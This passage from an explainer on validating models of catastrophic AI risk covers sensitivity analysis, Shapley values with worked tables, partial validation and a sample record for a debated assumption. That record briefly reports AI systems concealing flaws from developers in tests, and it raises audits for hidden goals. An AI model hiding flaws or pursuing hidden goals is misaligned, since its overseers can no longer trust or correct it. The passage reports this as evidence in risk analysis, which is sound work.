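An insurer can test a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for outcomes to test a model of catastrophic AI risk would defeat the model's purpose. The 22 experts at their workshop identified some partial standards for judging such models, but didn't settle what standard should replace testing against outcomes.

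One way to test the weights is sensitivity analysis, which varies an input to see how far the result moves. If even large changes in an input barely move the result, an error in that input may not matter much. Another way is to check whether the inputs' *Shapley values* are stable. A Shapley value is an input's share of the change between two results, averaged over every order in which the analyst could have changed the inputs.

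Suppose a risk is the product of two probabilities, and a panel raises the first from a baseline of 0.1 to 0.6 and the second from 0.5 to 0.8. The risk rises from 0.05 to 0.48.

| Order of changes | Rise due to the first input | Rise due to the second input |
|---|---|---|
| First input, then second | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Second input, then first | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.325 | 0.105 |

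The first input matters more. If a second panel instead raises the inputs to 0.15 and 0.9, the Shapley values are 0.035 and 0.05, and the order reverses. Jackson and colleagues treat a stable order across different sets of answers as a sign that the model is internally coherent, though not that it is accurate. For debated assumptions, running the test separately for each school would be useful, because a reversal would show that the schools disagree about which step matters most. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement.

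*Partial validation* tests one piece of a model against data. For example, some studies measure how much better novice hackers do at a challenge when they have unrestricted access to an AI system. The analyst can compare the result with the model's estimate before using the result to update the model. This is a fairly direct test of the estimate for a step in a cyberattack. Auditing a current system for hidden goals is a weaker test of claim A, because the claim is about more advanced systems.

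Past incidents can also help test the weights, but sources report very different losses from the same kinds of attack. Attacks made without AI will also get harder to find for comparison as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see.

Analysts can also compare models with different structures. As Jackson and colleagues note, two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be all a decision maker needs. This agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share their main assumptions, since otherwise treating it as extra evidence would be another case of double counting.

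### A record for each assumption

Weights also go out of date. The latest AI Impacts survey was published 21 months after its answers were collected. The record of evidence and confidence levels that Jackson and colleagues recommend therefore needs regular review. The workshop participants disagreed on how often to update a model, but most thought events should trigger updates, rather than the calendar alone. Their examples included a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, new test results and the failure of a core assumption.

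It makes sense to put the triggers in the record itself. The entries below are invented and continue the example of Ada and Ben.

| Field | Entry for claim A |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ordinary training leaves advanced AI systems with goals nobody intended |
| What counts | A system pursues such a goal over several weeks; flattering users does not count |
| Date of answers | September 2026, with the reversed wording in October |
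| Positions | Ada's theory: weight 0.5, probability 0.9. Ben's theory: weight 0.5, probability 0.1 |
| Evidence for | In some tests, current systems concealed flaws from their developers |
| Evidence against | Further training removed most of the flaws that developers found |
| Confidence | Low, because the systems in question don't exist yet and the theories conflict |
| Shared sources | Both experts rely on the same three papers about current systems |
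| Effect on the risk | 0.81 if Ada's theory is right, 0.01 if Ben's is |
| Triggers | The audit reports; one of the three papers fails to replicate; a new system completes tasks twice as long as the best system could in September 2026 |
| Agreed response to the audit | Ada's theory gets a weight of 0.8 if the audit finds a hidden goal, and 0.2 if it finds none |
| Next review | September 2027, if nothing triggers one sooner |

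The third trigger includes a number because companies release "more capable" systems all the time. The agreed response matters most because it commits Ada and Ben before either knows the result. The other triggers are too open-ended for the experts to agree on a response in advance, so if one occurs, the analyst will have to question them again.

Somebody also needs the authority, money and access to watch for these events. Some of the relevant information, such as logs of how attackers use an AI system, belongs to the companies. The workshop participants also thought fear of legal consequences might stop people from disclosing a danger before there was a fix for it. Whoever keeps the record should also keep its old versions, so that readers can check whether a weight changed because of new evidence or because a new analyst took over.
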